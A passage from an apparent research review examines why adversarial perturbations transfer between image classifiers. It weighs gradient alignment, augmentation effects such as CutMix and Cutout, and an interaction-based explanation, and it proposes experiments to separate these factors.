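The explanation for the falling alignment is less certain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on perturbed images shifts a network away from the ordinary data its targets were trained on. They support this with results from data augmentation, which also alters the training data. For example, CutMix, which pastes part of one photograph into another and mixes their labels, reduced alignment with the VGG-16 from 0.141 to 0.036. Even its mildest setting lowered success at 8/255 from 71.4% to 37.6%.

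But CutMix changes the labels, while adversarial training keeps them. Cutout, which hides part of an image and also keeps the label, lowered alignment much less. The augmentation results therefore show that changing the training data can reduce alignment, but strong adversarial training may do so for a different reason, such as the loss of non-robust features that Springer and colleagues propose.

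Zhang and colleagues extend their argument to vision transformers, whose adversarial examples often transfer poorly. They suggest that the heavy augmentation usually used in training partly explains this. Adversarial examples from a ViT trained with SAM transferred better to all six targets than those from a standard ViT, by 11 to 32 percentage points, even though the SAM model was less accurate on clean images. However, the standard model had also been pre-trained on a much larger dataset, while the SAM model was trained from scratch, so a fair test would need models that differ only in augmentation.

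### What the interaction account predicts

The paper on twelve methods also claims that using an adversarially trained source reduces interactions, so the interaction account should cover these results. On its own, the account predicts that transfer will improve steadily and then level off, without a peak, because stronger adversarial training keeps making the source smoother, which lowers the upper limit on interactions. A peak would require interactions to rise again in strongly robust sources, or some other factor to outweigh their effect.

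The paper's explanation of why large interactions harm transfer offers such a factor. It attributes the harm to the source and target having different runner-up categories. An untargeted attack pushes the source towards its runner-up, but the target may be closer to classifying the image as something else. This difference between the models would also reduce their gradient alignment. So to explain the peak, the account probably has to include something very like alignment.

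One result supports an explanation based on interactions, or at least on something specific to the perturbation. Wang and colleagues found that a heavier penalty on interactions improved transfer. The source model's smoothness and its alignment with each target model on clean images stayed fixed, so neither can explain the gain. The remaining possible explanations include lower interactions, a flatter region around the perturbed image and the averaging of many gradients.

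To separate the effect of interaction from those of flatness and gradient averaging, researchers could make many perturbations of the same photograph on one source model. They would compare only perturbations that have equal length, do equal damage to the source, have equally flat surroundings and were computed with the same number of gradients. The average interactions of these perturbations would include positive, negative and near-zero values. If perturbations with lower interactions still fooled more target models, interaction would have an effect of its own. If the difference disappeared, interaction would probably have been a by-product of flatness or averaging.

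The researchers should also measure how well each perturbation aligns with the target model's gradient, and analyse the results both with and without matching perturbations on this alignment. Low interaction might improve transfer by increasing this alignment, in which case matching would hide a real effect.

An easier test would add the average interaction to Zhang and colleagues' comparison across sources. One could fit transfer success to alignment and smoothness on half of the sources, then check whether adding interaction improves the predictions for the other half, especially for sources past the peak, where smoothness and transfer move in opposite directions.
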